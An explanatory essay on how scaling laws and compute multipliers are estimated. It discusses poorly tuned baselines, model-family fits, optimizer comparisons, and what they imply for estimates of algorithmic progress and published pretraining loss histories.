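Developers often release a family of models that share a recipe and differ in size. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 models from more than 40 such families, including Pythia, OPT, OLMo and GPT-3. For each family, they set aside the largest model, fitted the surface L(N, D) to the others, and predicted the largest model's loss late in training. They fitted more than 1,000 laws this way and measured each law's absolute relative error, the gap between predicted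 and actual loss as a percentage of actual loss.

The best error they typically obtained was about 4 per cent. They consider this good enough for many decisions, because they found reports of losses varying by up to 3.5 per cent between random seeds, and they found no widely adopted modelling change based on a difference of less than 4 per cent. For comparison, assuming that the largest model would do no better than the smaller ones gave an average error of 18 per cent.

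A 4 per cent error is a lenient standard for estimating the level of the loss. On the published Chinchilla frontier at 10^23 FLOPs, it corresponds to a factor of four to seven in compute, depending on whether the estimate is too high or too low. A training recipe that needed 1.4 times less compute to reach the same loss would lower the loss at that budget by only about 0.8 per cent. A released model family can therefore give a rough forecast of its next member's loss, but it usually can't show how much better one good recipe is than another.

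Choshen and colleagues call five models a safe bet for fitting a scaling law. Adding more small models often helps as much as adding a larger one, because each model's loss is partly due to chance. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest model's loss to within 10 per cent. Models closer in size to the target generally gave better forecasts, but including the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made the forecast for that family worse.

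Such a model is hard to spot in advance. The team left out each model in turn to see which one the others predicted worst. In 58 per cent of cases, dropping that model from the fit raised the error on the real target more than dropping any other would have.

They also recommend fitting losses from the middle of training as well as the end, but discarding those from the first 10 billion tokens. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, this cut errors from over 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite several studies in which seemingly minor choices like this one substantially changed the fitted law. The advice is suitable for forecasts within a family but not for finding the frontier, because losses from partway through a run usually lie above it.

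One way to use less compute is to borrow the constants for model size, A and α, from an earlier study and estimate the rest from a single new model. Using only checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, this method predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1 per cent. It did worse on the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, where the error was 37 per cent when the single model had 8.7 billion parameters, 25 per cent when it had 13 billion and 15 per cent when it had 30 billion. Training the target model itself for about 30 per cent of its run also gave a reliable forecast, but this takes a lot of compute.

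Borrowing a slope is risky because all five constants of the surface differed widely between families. Families with a larger α also had a larger A, and log A was nearly linear in α. Choshen and colleagues suggest that scaling laws may have fewer degrees of freedom than the formula allows. The same pattern would appear if each family's data fixed the size penalty A/N^α near the measured sizes but left A and α individually uncertain. In that case, fitting a family could estimate the loss well within its own range but estimate the slope poorly.

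Models trained with one recipe may share a steady offset from the frontier, because the developers probably made the same mistakes at every size. But using the same settings at every size does not guarantee a steady offset. EleutherAI trained all the main Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had more than 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. If the best ratio is 20, the earlier tolerance formula gives the smallest model about 38 per cent extra reducible loss and the largest almost none. A curve fitted to final loss against compute would then have an exponent about 0.06 too high, an error of more than a third.

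### Models from many developers

Most families have too few members for a good fit, so some researchers pool models from many developers. The difficulty is that developers differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by placing a measure of general capability between compute and the task of interest:

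capability = a_f + b_f·log C

task score = σ(w·capability + k)

σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The constants a_f and b_f belong to a family f and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The constants w and k belong to the task and are the same for every family.

The team derived measures of capability from the standard benchmark scores of 77 base models in 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80 per cent. Within each family, the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

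They then fitted the task formula to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and used it to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more. On tasks that other researchers had described as improving suddenly with scale, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. They published the formulas before checking them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. A well-chosen set of 12 models worked almost as well as all 47.

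These successful forecasts predict one kind of score from a model's other scores, so the model must already be trained. To predict what a planned run will achieve, a developer still needs a_f and b_f for its own recipe, and estimating them takes several models trained with that recipe. Ruan and colleagues say that the cost of ordinary scaling experiments is unavoidable when the aim is to optimise pretraining.

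Pooling model families does not give a slope that applies to all of them either. *AI Cartography* (2026) estimates how the effect of scale varies across benchmarks, contributors and architectures, and finds that the standard deviation of the slope is 94 per cent of its average. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that including more families makes the average slope more precise but less applicable to any particular recipe. Comparisons between families are also confounded. If the developers with the most compute also have the best data, for example, the pooled slope for compute includes part of the benefit of the data.

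Another approach is to estimate the best score that each compute budget has produced, rather than the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the evaluations were of post-trained models, which developers have trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. For each of six benchmarks, the team fitted an S-shaped curve that about 98 per cent of scores should fall below. To do this, they penalised a prediction that was too low 49 times as heavily as one that was too high by the same amount. Using the 98th percentile instead of the maximum keeps a few outliers from determining the curve.

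At 10^24 FLOPs of pretraining, the estimated boundary is 83 per cent on IFEval (instruction following), 54 per cent on the hardest MATH benchmark problems, and 42 per cent on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). To see whether such boundaries last, the team fitted them to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent, but in mathematics the boundary kept rising.

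To run fewer evaluations, the team also developed a method that picks the models expected to reduce the curve's uncertainty most, while spreading them across the compute range. It uses only each model's size and pretraining compute. About 20 per cent of the full evaluation budget gave nearly the same boundaries, and 5 per cent was enough for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The method saves only on evaluation, because other people had already paid for the training.

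Zhang and colleagues stress that the boundary describes the models they observed, and that the true limit could be higher. They also estimate a separate boundary from parameter count and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, this boundary on the hard MATH problems rises from 3 per cent at the earliest date to 94 per cent at the latest. Part of that rise may come from training models of the same size on more tokens, but an analyst who had taken the early boundary for the best possible score would have greatly underestimated it.

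The boundary also depends on which models people choose to publish. If thousands of users upload mediocre variants of one base model, the 98th percentile at that budget falls, even though the best achievable score hasn't changed. The spread of results from a random search gives some indication of how much improvement remains, but the spread of released models gives no comparable estimate because developers don't choose recipes at random.

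### Ranking options at one small size

A developer choosing between datasets may not need a scaling law. The usual shortcut is to train one small model on each dataset and pick the dataset whose model does best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. It measured how often a method picked the dataset that gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over ten benchmarks.

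Ranking datasets using models with 150 million parameters gave the right order for about 80 per cent of pairs. Training one such model takes about 2 per cent of the compute of a run at the largest size. Eight versions of a scaling law predicted each dataset's performance from models of several sizes, but none made better decisions than the single-size ranking for the same compute.

Ranking datasets at one model size ignores any difference in slope between them, so it can't predict that one will overtake another. But it involves no extrapolation, and errors that affect all the datasets alike cancel. A fitted law can in principle predict a crossover, but it adds a separate extrapolation error for each dataset. The better fits missed the actual benchmark accuracy by about 6 per cent on average, enough to reverse many close comparisons.

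The version that treated parameters and tokens separately had an average error of 231 per cent, probably because every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Models that are good for ranking datasets can evidently be useless for estimating the separate effects of parameters and tokens.

The choice of score also mattered. Small models scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by the share of questions they got right, predicted the better dataset more than 80 per cent of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01 per cent of the target's compute.

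Magnusson's team set the learning rate and batch size by a rule based on model size and did not tune them for each dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a developer who picks a dataset will then tune the large model for it. They compared the DCLM dataset with a version from which they had removed more repeated text. For a 125-million-parameter model, DCLM gave the lower loss at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition did at a slightly higher rate.

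They then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models, of up to 1 billion parameters, tuned separately for each dataset. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, the small models ordered fewer than about 78 per cent of pairs of datasets correctly. With learning rates 10 to 100 times lower, the correlation rose above 0.92, which corresponds to more than about 88 per cent of pairs.

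To explain this, Wang and colleagues approximate the effect of a single training step on the validation loss, the loss on text held back from training:

change in loss ≈ −η·(g_val · g) + (η²/2)·(gᵀHg)

η is the learning rate, g is the gradient from the training data, g_val is the gradient from the validation text, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training data push the model in a useful direction. The second contains the square of the learning rate, so it almost disappears when the rate is tiny. At ordinary rates it can outweigh a small difference in the first term and reverse the ranking. The team proves a related result for a simple class of models, but for language models the evidence is experimental and covers only training that uses each text once.

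A model trained at a tiny learning rate ends far above the frontier, so these runs are not useful for estimating the level or slope of the frontier loss. They still rank datasets well, because the low rate affects the loss on every dataset in much the same way. Runs therefore don't need to be close to the frontier to rank options, as long as the excess loss does not favour one of them.

### A borrowed baseline

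To show that a new optimizer saves compute, researchers compare it with AdamW, the standard choice, and many take the settings for AdamW from an earlier paper. Researchers have claimed that several new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that much of this speedup came from weak baselines. Several of the papers used the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the largest speedup claimed for the new optimizers.

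The team compared 11 optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, mostly trained on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They began with six combinations of model size and training length. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They then retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale, using six more combinations. Finally, they fitted formulas to the best values and used the formulas to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

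In one published example, changing the warmup and batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263, even though it started with a good learning rate. On the Chinchilla frontier, a model this small would need roughly 15 to 20 per cent more compute to achieve the same gain, which is more than half the advantage that many of the new methods turned out to have.

To measure a speedup, the team fitted AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens at each model size, then used the fit to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. Comparing two losses at the same budget shows only which method reached the lower loss. Converting the gap into a compute multiplier, the factor by which one procedure needs less compute than another, also requires the slope of the baseline's curve. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion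 parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

The optimizers' ranking also depended on training length. Muon did best at up to four times the usual token-to-parameter ratio, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Some rankings changed during training as the learning rate decayed, so Wen and colleagues advise comparing optimizers only at the end of training. Magnusson's team, by contrast, found that partly trained models ranked datasets as well as finished models that had used the same compute. Their runs all used the same kind of learning-rate schedule, whereas optimizers can respond differently to decay.

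Even careful re-tests can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also compared 11 methods, but two relatives of AdamW, Mars and AdEMAMix, did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The other team tuned its small models most extensively with batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. They also cite differences in how the two teams tuned the learning rate of larger models.

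The decline to 1.1 is also open to doubt, because Qiu and colleagues saw none when they scaled the settings correctly. Wen's team checked its extrapolated settings with a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters, and they came within 0.003 nats of the best loss, but it ran this check only for AdamW. If the formulas were less accurate for Muon, the AdamW baseline would have been closer to its frontier than Muon was to its own, which is the reverse of the problem the study set out to correct.

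*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, therefore recommends a comparable tuning budget for every method. For AdamW it lists nine things to tune or check, including the learning rate, warmup, decay schedule, weight decay and batch size. Copying AdamW's settings to the new method would also be unfair, because the best values can differ. Wen's team found the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for the optimizer Lion.

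### When an ad hoc point is informative

A ranking of two options is reliable only if the gap between them is larger than both the variation between seeds and the improvement either could plausibly get from further tuning. The ranking is also safer if the options have similar slopes and the target is not much larger than the test models. When two models use borrowed settings, a 1 per cent difference in loss is weak evidence that one option is better, but a 10 per cent difference probably reflects a real advantage at that size.

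Excess loss in the baseline makes a compute multiplier too large, and excess loss in the new method makes it too small. Comparing a well-tuned new method with a borrowed baseline therefore gives an upper limit on the multiplier at that scale, while comparing a hastily tuned new method with a well-tuned baseline gives a lower limit. If neither is well tuned, the estimate can be wrong in either direction, which is a common problem when people compare algorithms from different years.

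A slope needs several sizes from one recipe and some evidence that their relative excess loss is steady. Three checks can reveal most of the serious problems at a small fraction of the cost of a full sweep:

- **Retune one size.** If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, a model a tenth as large as the biggest one takes a hundredth of the compute. Fifteen combinations of learning rate and batch size then add 15 per cent to the cost of the biggest run. If the loss falls by as much as the difference under study, the original comparison meant little. Retuning a second size shows whether the gain changes with scale, which would distort the slope.
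- **Change the token-to-parameter ratio.** Train the same small model on four times as many tokens, with a learning-rate schedule to match. For two procedures this adds about 8 per cent of the biggest run. If their order changes, as it did for Muon and Soap, the ranking holds only for particular training lengths.
- **Hold out the largest model.** Fit the trend to the others and predict its loss. This needs no new training, and it shows whether the trend continues within the family. The error must be small compared with the difference that matters, which for two good recipes may be less than 1 per cent of the loss. A family can pass this test while lying well above the frontier, which only retuning can detect.

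## What does this mean for estimates of AI progress?

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in training compute and algorithmic progress, meaning learning procedures that achieve more with the same compute. They can estimate compute from chip sales, budgets and developers' disclosures. Algorithmic progress is harder to observe, so they express it as a compute multiplier between an older procedure and a newer one. A multiplier compares the two procedures' compute-optimal frontiers, but many estimates come from models that nobody has shown to be on either frontier.

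### What a compute multiplier compares

Suppose an older and a newer procedure share the same irreducible loss, and their reducible losses on the frontier are K_old·C^(−a_old) and K_new·C^(−a_new). Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the older procedure needs to match the newer one trained with compute C. Dividing that amount by C gives

multiplier = (K_old/K_new)^(1/a_old) · C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

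If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and a single multiplier describes the improvement at every scale. If the newer procedure has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute, so it means little without the compute budget at which it was measured.

Excess loss in the older procedure inflates the multiplier, especially when that procedure's curve is shallow. A 10 per cent excess nearly doubles the multiplier at an exponent of 0.15 and roughly quadruples it at 0.07. Older architectures may well have the shallower curves, which would make the multiplier more sensitive to poor tuning of them, and people have usually tuned them less than newer ones.

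Better tuning can be progress. When developers stopped following Kaplan's law for dividing compute between model size and training data, their models improved without any new architecture, and a history of what developers achieved should include that gain. But an estimate of how much better transformers are than earlier networks should exclude it, because the earlier networks could have been tuned better too.

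### Estimates from published models

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives their estimate of the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 as 22,000-fold.

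Ho and colleagues did not retrain the older models. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla surface to the reported losses:

L = E + A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

The factors q_N and q_D describe how efficiently a training procedure uses parameters and data, and both grow exponentially with the calendar year. If q_D doubles, a given number of tokens improves a model as much as twice that number did before.

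This formula treats all models from one year as equally efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ and choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates progress. But laboratories with better methods might need less data to stay ahead of their competitors, and if they usually use less, the fit overestimates progress. Tuning quality is one unrecorded difference that could cause either error.

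Whitfill simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and publication years. With a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year, the estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and unobserved quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

There is some evidence that the published estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues found a data exponent β of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so it could be about nine times too high, according to Whitfill's first-pass calculation. Taken literally, this would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13 per cent. That is hard to believe, and Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to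 the scale of the models in their dataset. The exponent could also be low if the larger runs were further above their own frontiers than the smaller ones.

### Measuring the older frontier

Experiments avoid this selection problem because the researchers decide how much compute each procedure gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Estimates that multiply the published gains of many separate improvements can therefore be far too high.

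To measure how the two architectures scale, the team then trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. It subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted power laws to the best results above 10^16 FLOPs. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. An early-style transformer, without four components that became standard after 2017, had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so the gain from those components was about the same at every scale.

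The historical total comes from extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers that follow Kaplan's law gives a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend multiplies that by 3.7, and the improvements that do not depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold (2.1-fold a year), which is 6.5 times smaller than the total from Ho and colleagues. The team suggests that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

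An error in the exponents could easily be that large. A 29-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter uses about 10^17 FLOPs, so the 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times larger. The successful loss forecasts described earlier extended at most about 300 times beyond their data. The transformer's exponent was 0.093, and the two measured ratios imply about 0.07 for the LSTM. An error of 0.005 in the LSTM's exponent would change the extrapolated gain by a factor of two or three. The team's claim about where the gains came from is more robust than its estimate of the total gain, because the two changes whose benefit depends on scale still account for most of the logarithmic gain when the gap between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller.

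### Was the LSTM tuned as well as the transformer?

The team gave the LSTM some advantages in the comparison. It tuned the learning rate the same way for both architectures and fitted a smooth rule for how it should change with size. It also tried two-layer LSTMs, but one layer was better at both the smallest and largest sizes tested. Finally, it removed dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, which was raising the loss.

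But the transformer's frontier is better established than the LSTM's. The transformer's exponent agrees with the values of 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and tuned far more thoroughly. The team found very little work on LSTM scaling for comparison, and it acknowledges that extensive sweeps at every scale might improve the LSTMs' scaling. Its experience with SGD, an older optimizer, shows how easily the wrong settings can make scaling look worse. The team found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128, but other researchers have since nearly closed the gap between SGD and Adam by finding the right settings.

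By the two-run formula given earlier, the LSTM's relative excess loss would only have to grow by about 12 per cent over a hundredfold range of compute to produce the whole difference in exponents. Poor settings could cause an error of that size. They are unlikely to explain the transformer's whole advantage, because it was already several times more efficient at the smallest scales. But they could account for a good part of the growth in that advantage, and the extrapolated total depends on that growth.

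### Why the rate depends on the starting point

When a multiplier grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older procedure serves as the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a developer who trains a larger model every year with the same algorithm, a mixture-of-experts transformer. The developer's efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year when the reference is an LSTM, because the gap between the two architectures widens as compute increases. If the reference is an ordinary dense transformer, the developer is always twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

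The figure of zero relies on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models save the same factor of two at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that suggest otherwise. One estimated savings of 7 times at 10^22 FLOPs, and the other 20 times at 10^20. Savings grew with compute in both studies, but the large gap between their estimates shows that the relationship is poorly measured. An online critique, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many newer techniques that the MIT experiments did not cover, including MuonClip (a variant of the Muon optimizer) and several refinements of attention and expert routing. The MIT study covers innovations only up to 2023, so it can't show that recent progress follows the same pattern.

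Scale dependence matters most for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. Forethought uses somewhat different totals from the same experiments. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rises 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOPs, it rises 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain comes from one change, the switch to transformers. A proposed international agreement would limit the size of training runs, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall depended on larger runs, the limit would stay effective for longer than its designers expect.

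The past rate of progress at fixed compute may still be a poor guide to the future. Forethought points out that larger compute budgets could let researchers find useful algorithms that nobody could have discovered at smaller scales. If compute stopped growing in the future, there might therefore be more left to find than if it had stopped growing in the past.

### How much this matters inside AI companies

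Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Many models of this process depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next by enough to sustain acceleration. Past estimates of r are too high because they come from years when compute was growing, and some algorithms give larger efficiency gains at larger scales. Part of the measured growth in efficiency therefore came from the added compute.

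Davidson (2026) accepts this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but expects the effect to be small for AI companies, because they probably compare their new algorithms with recent ones instead of with LSTMs. In an example with made-up numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, they would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of larger compute, it would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOPs. If the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute would be 2.5 times.

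Frequent comparisons do limit the bias. With the exponents from the LSTM and transformer experiments, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.4 when compute triples, compared with more than 40 when compute grows 100,000-fold. But the remaining bias may be larger than "small" suggests. r depends on the logarithm of the gain, which falls by about a quarter in Davidson's example. That would lower an estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.91, from above the threshold to below it.

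Davidson is guessing at how companies calculate their multipliers, including the rumoured tenfold yearly gains. The method also assumes that the company has an accurate scaling curve for last year's algorithms and can extend it to ten times the budget of last year's model. If staff have spent a year refining the settings for the new algorithms without revisiting those for the old ones, the excess loss in the old curve will look like progress.

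### Retraining seven years of recipes and data

A larger retraining experiment, published in September 2026, separated progress in models from progress in data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one open model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of these recipes and datasets at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOPs. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

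At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The product of these factors is 44, but the experimenters measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. Even so, the compute multipliers combine to much less than their product, as the individual gains did in the MIT experiments.

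At each compute budget, the experimenters varied the model size to find the best split between model size and training data for every combination of recipe and dataset. They chose the split that minimized loss on held-out text from each dataset. That split may not give the best model size for the benchmarks, but loss changes so little near the optimum that this probably had a minor effect.

Their compute count is more questionable because, like Kaplan and colleagues, they left the embeddings and the output head out of 6ND. This distorts the count most for small models. The distortion does not cancel in a multiplier, which compares an older procedure at a large budget with a newer one at a small budget. For models with the original GPT-2 shapes, counting the head would reduce a twelvefold gain to roughly tenfold.

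They tuned only the peak learning rate. For six of the seven recipes, they swept it at five combinations of model size and token-to-parameter ratio, using three sizes and two ratios, and fitted a formula with shared exponents and a separate constant for each recipe. For OLMo 2, they used the learning rates its developers had published for small models. They also confirmed that their rates were at or near the optimum at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs, which is better evidence than most comparisons of old and new methods provide.

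Every run used batches of 262,144 tokens. By the rule from Porian and colleagues, this is about twice the best batch size for the smallest runs and less than half the best for the largest. This mismatch affected all the recipes, but perhaps not equally. Because tuning was limited, the researchers expect the true uncertainty in the gains from model recipes to be larger than their error bars show.

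The 2022-era GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it reached a lower loss on held-out text from a filtered web dataset. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks mostly test ordinary English, so they measure little of what the Pile added. A coding test would probably rank the datasets differently, and the twelvefold gain applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark set.

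It is unclear whether the ratio between data and model gains would be similar in the largest runs. Small models have little spare capacity, so they may benefit more from carefully filtered text than large models do. Several changes to model recipes mainly keep very large runs stable, so they save no compute at 10^19 FLOPs. If both effects are strong, better recipes could matter more than better data at the scale of current models.

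The table compares the yearly gains from these estimates. The estimates cover different periods and measure different things, so not all of the differences between them come from errors.

| Estimate | Period | Basis | Yearly gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Fit to published models | 2.8 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated along with growing compute | 2.1 times |
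| Forethought | 2017–2025 | The same experiments, compute fixed at 10^18 FLOPs | 1.9 times |
| Retrained recipes and datasets | 2019–2025 | Benchmark scores at up to 10^19 FLOPs | 1.6 times |

### Loss histories of single models

In November 2026, OpenAI released several years of pretraining losses for its own models, which outsiders had never had. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. The figures are log-perplexities, another name for cross-entropy loss. They describe base models, which have not yet had the reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason at length and act as assistants.

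Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

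Each point in the series combines the learning procedure, the compute and the quality of the tuning, so we can't conclude from the series alone that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. OpenAI could have produced the same curve by improving its algorithms, by using more compute for each run, or by fixing a procedure that had been performing badly.

The forum commenter gw argues for a mixture of these in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used compute it had previously been unable to exploit. That would make the early slope unusually low and the later one unusually high. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce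 major mathematical results about 0.76. The average fall from 2022 to 2026 is less dramatic, at about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the early rate.

The measurement may also have affected the curve's shape. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token tends to raise the loss per token, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the improvement in 2024 and make the later acceleration look larger. The held-out dataset is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

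A fall in loss can't be converted into a compute multiplier without a frontier, even if the fall is measured perfectly. Suppose a model's loss starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.156 in a year, and the scaling exponent is 0.15. If the irreducible loss on this text is 0.3, the improvement is equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute. If it is 0.5, the multiplier is 27, and if it is 0.6, about 130. The published series does not show which value is right, and the exponent for OpenAI's code could also differ from 0.15.

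Kaplan (2026) responded in December with a loss history for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Both companies' curves slope downwards, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only their shapes are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A lower loss for one company would therefore not mean that it had the better model.

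Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

### Loss and capability can diverge

Pretraining loss also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

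Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this effect for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores among all downloadable reasoning models. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

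The divergence also occurs in the other direction, as OpenAI's loss series has a sharp break in 2026 that broader capability indices lack. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold change in slope is weak evidence of a similar change in what the models can do.

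### What the companies could publish

Even without measured frontiers, a loss history is useful because each point sets an upper limit on the company's frontier loss at that date and budget. With a fixed test set and a consistent tokenizer, it can also show when pretraining stalled and resumed, though not how long the new rate will last. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. A developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the rate since February 2026, a little over a year at the average rate since 2022, and about three years at the earlier rate.

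The training compute of each model would be the most useful addition. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If two models have the same loss and both were trained close to their frontiers, the ratio of their compute is the multiplier between their training procedures. OpenAI has already published the losses, so the compute figures for these two models would be enough for a first estimate.

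Checking that proviso would require a company to publish the scaling curves for its old and new procedures and explain how it tuned each one. Davidson asks companies for data that would separate the gain at constant compute from the gain from larger runs. In the example above, that means training one more model with the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 budget, which takes a third of the compute used for the new model. A series of smaller runs with both procedures would take far less compute and would also show whether the multiplier changes with scale.
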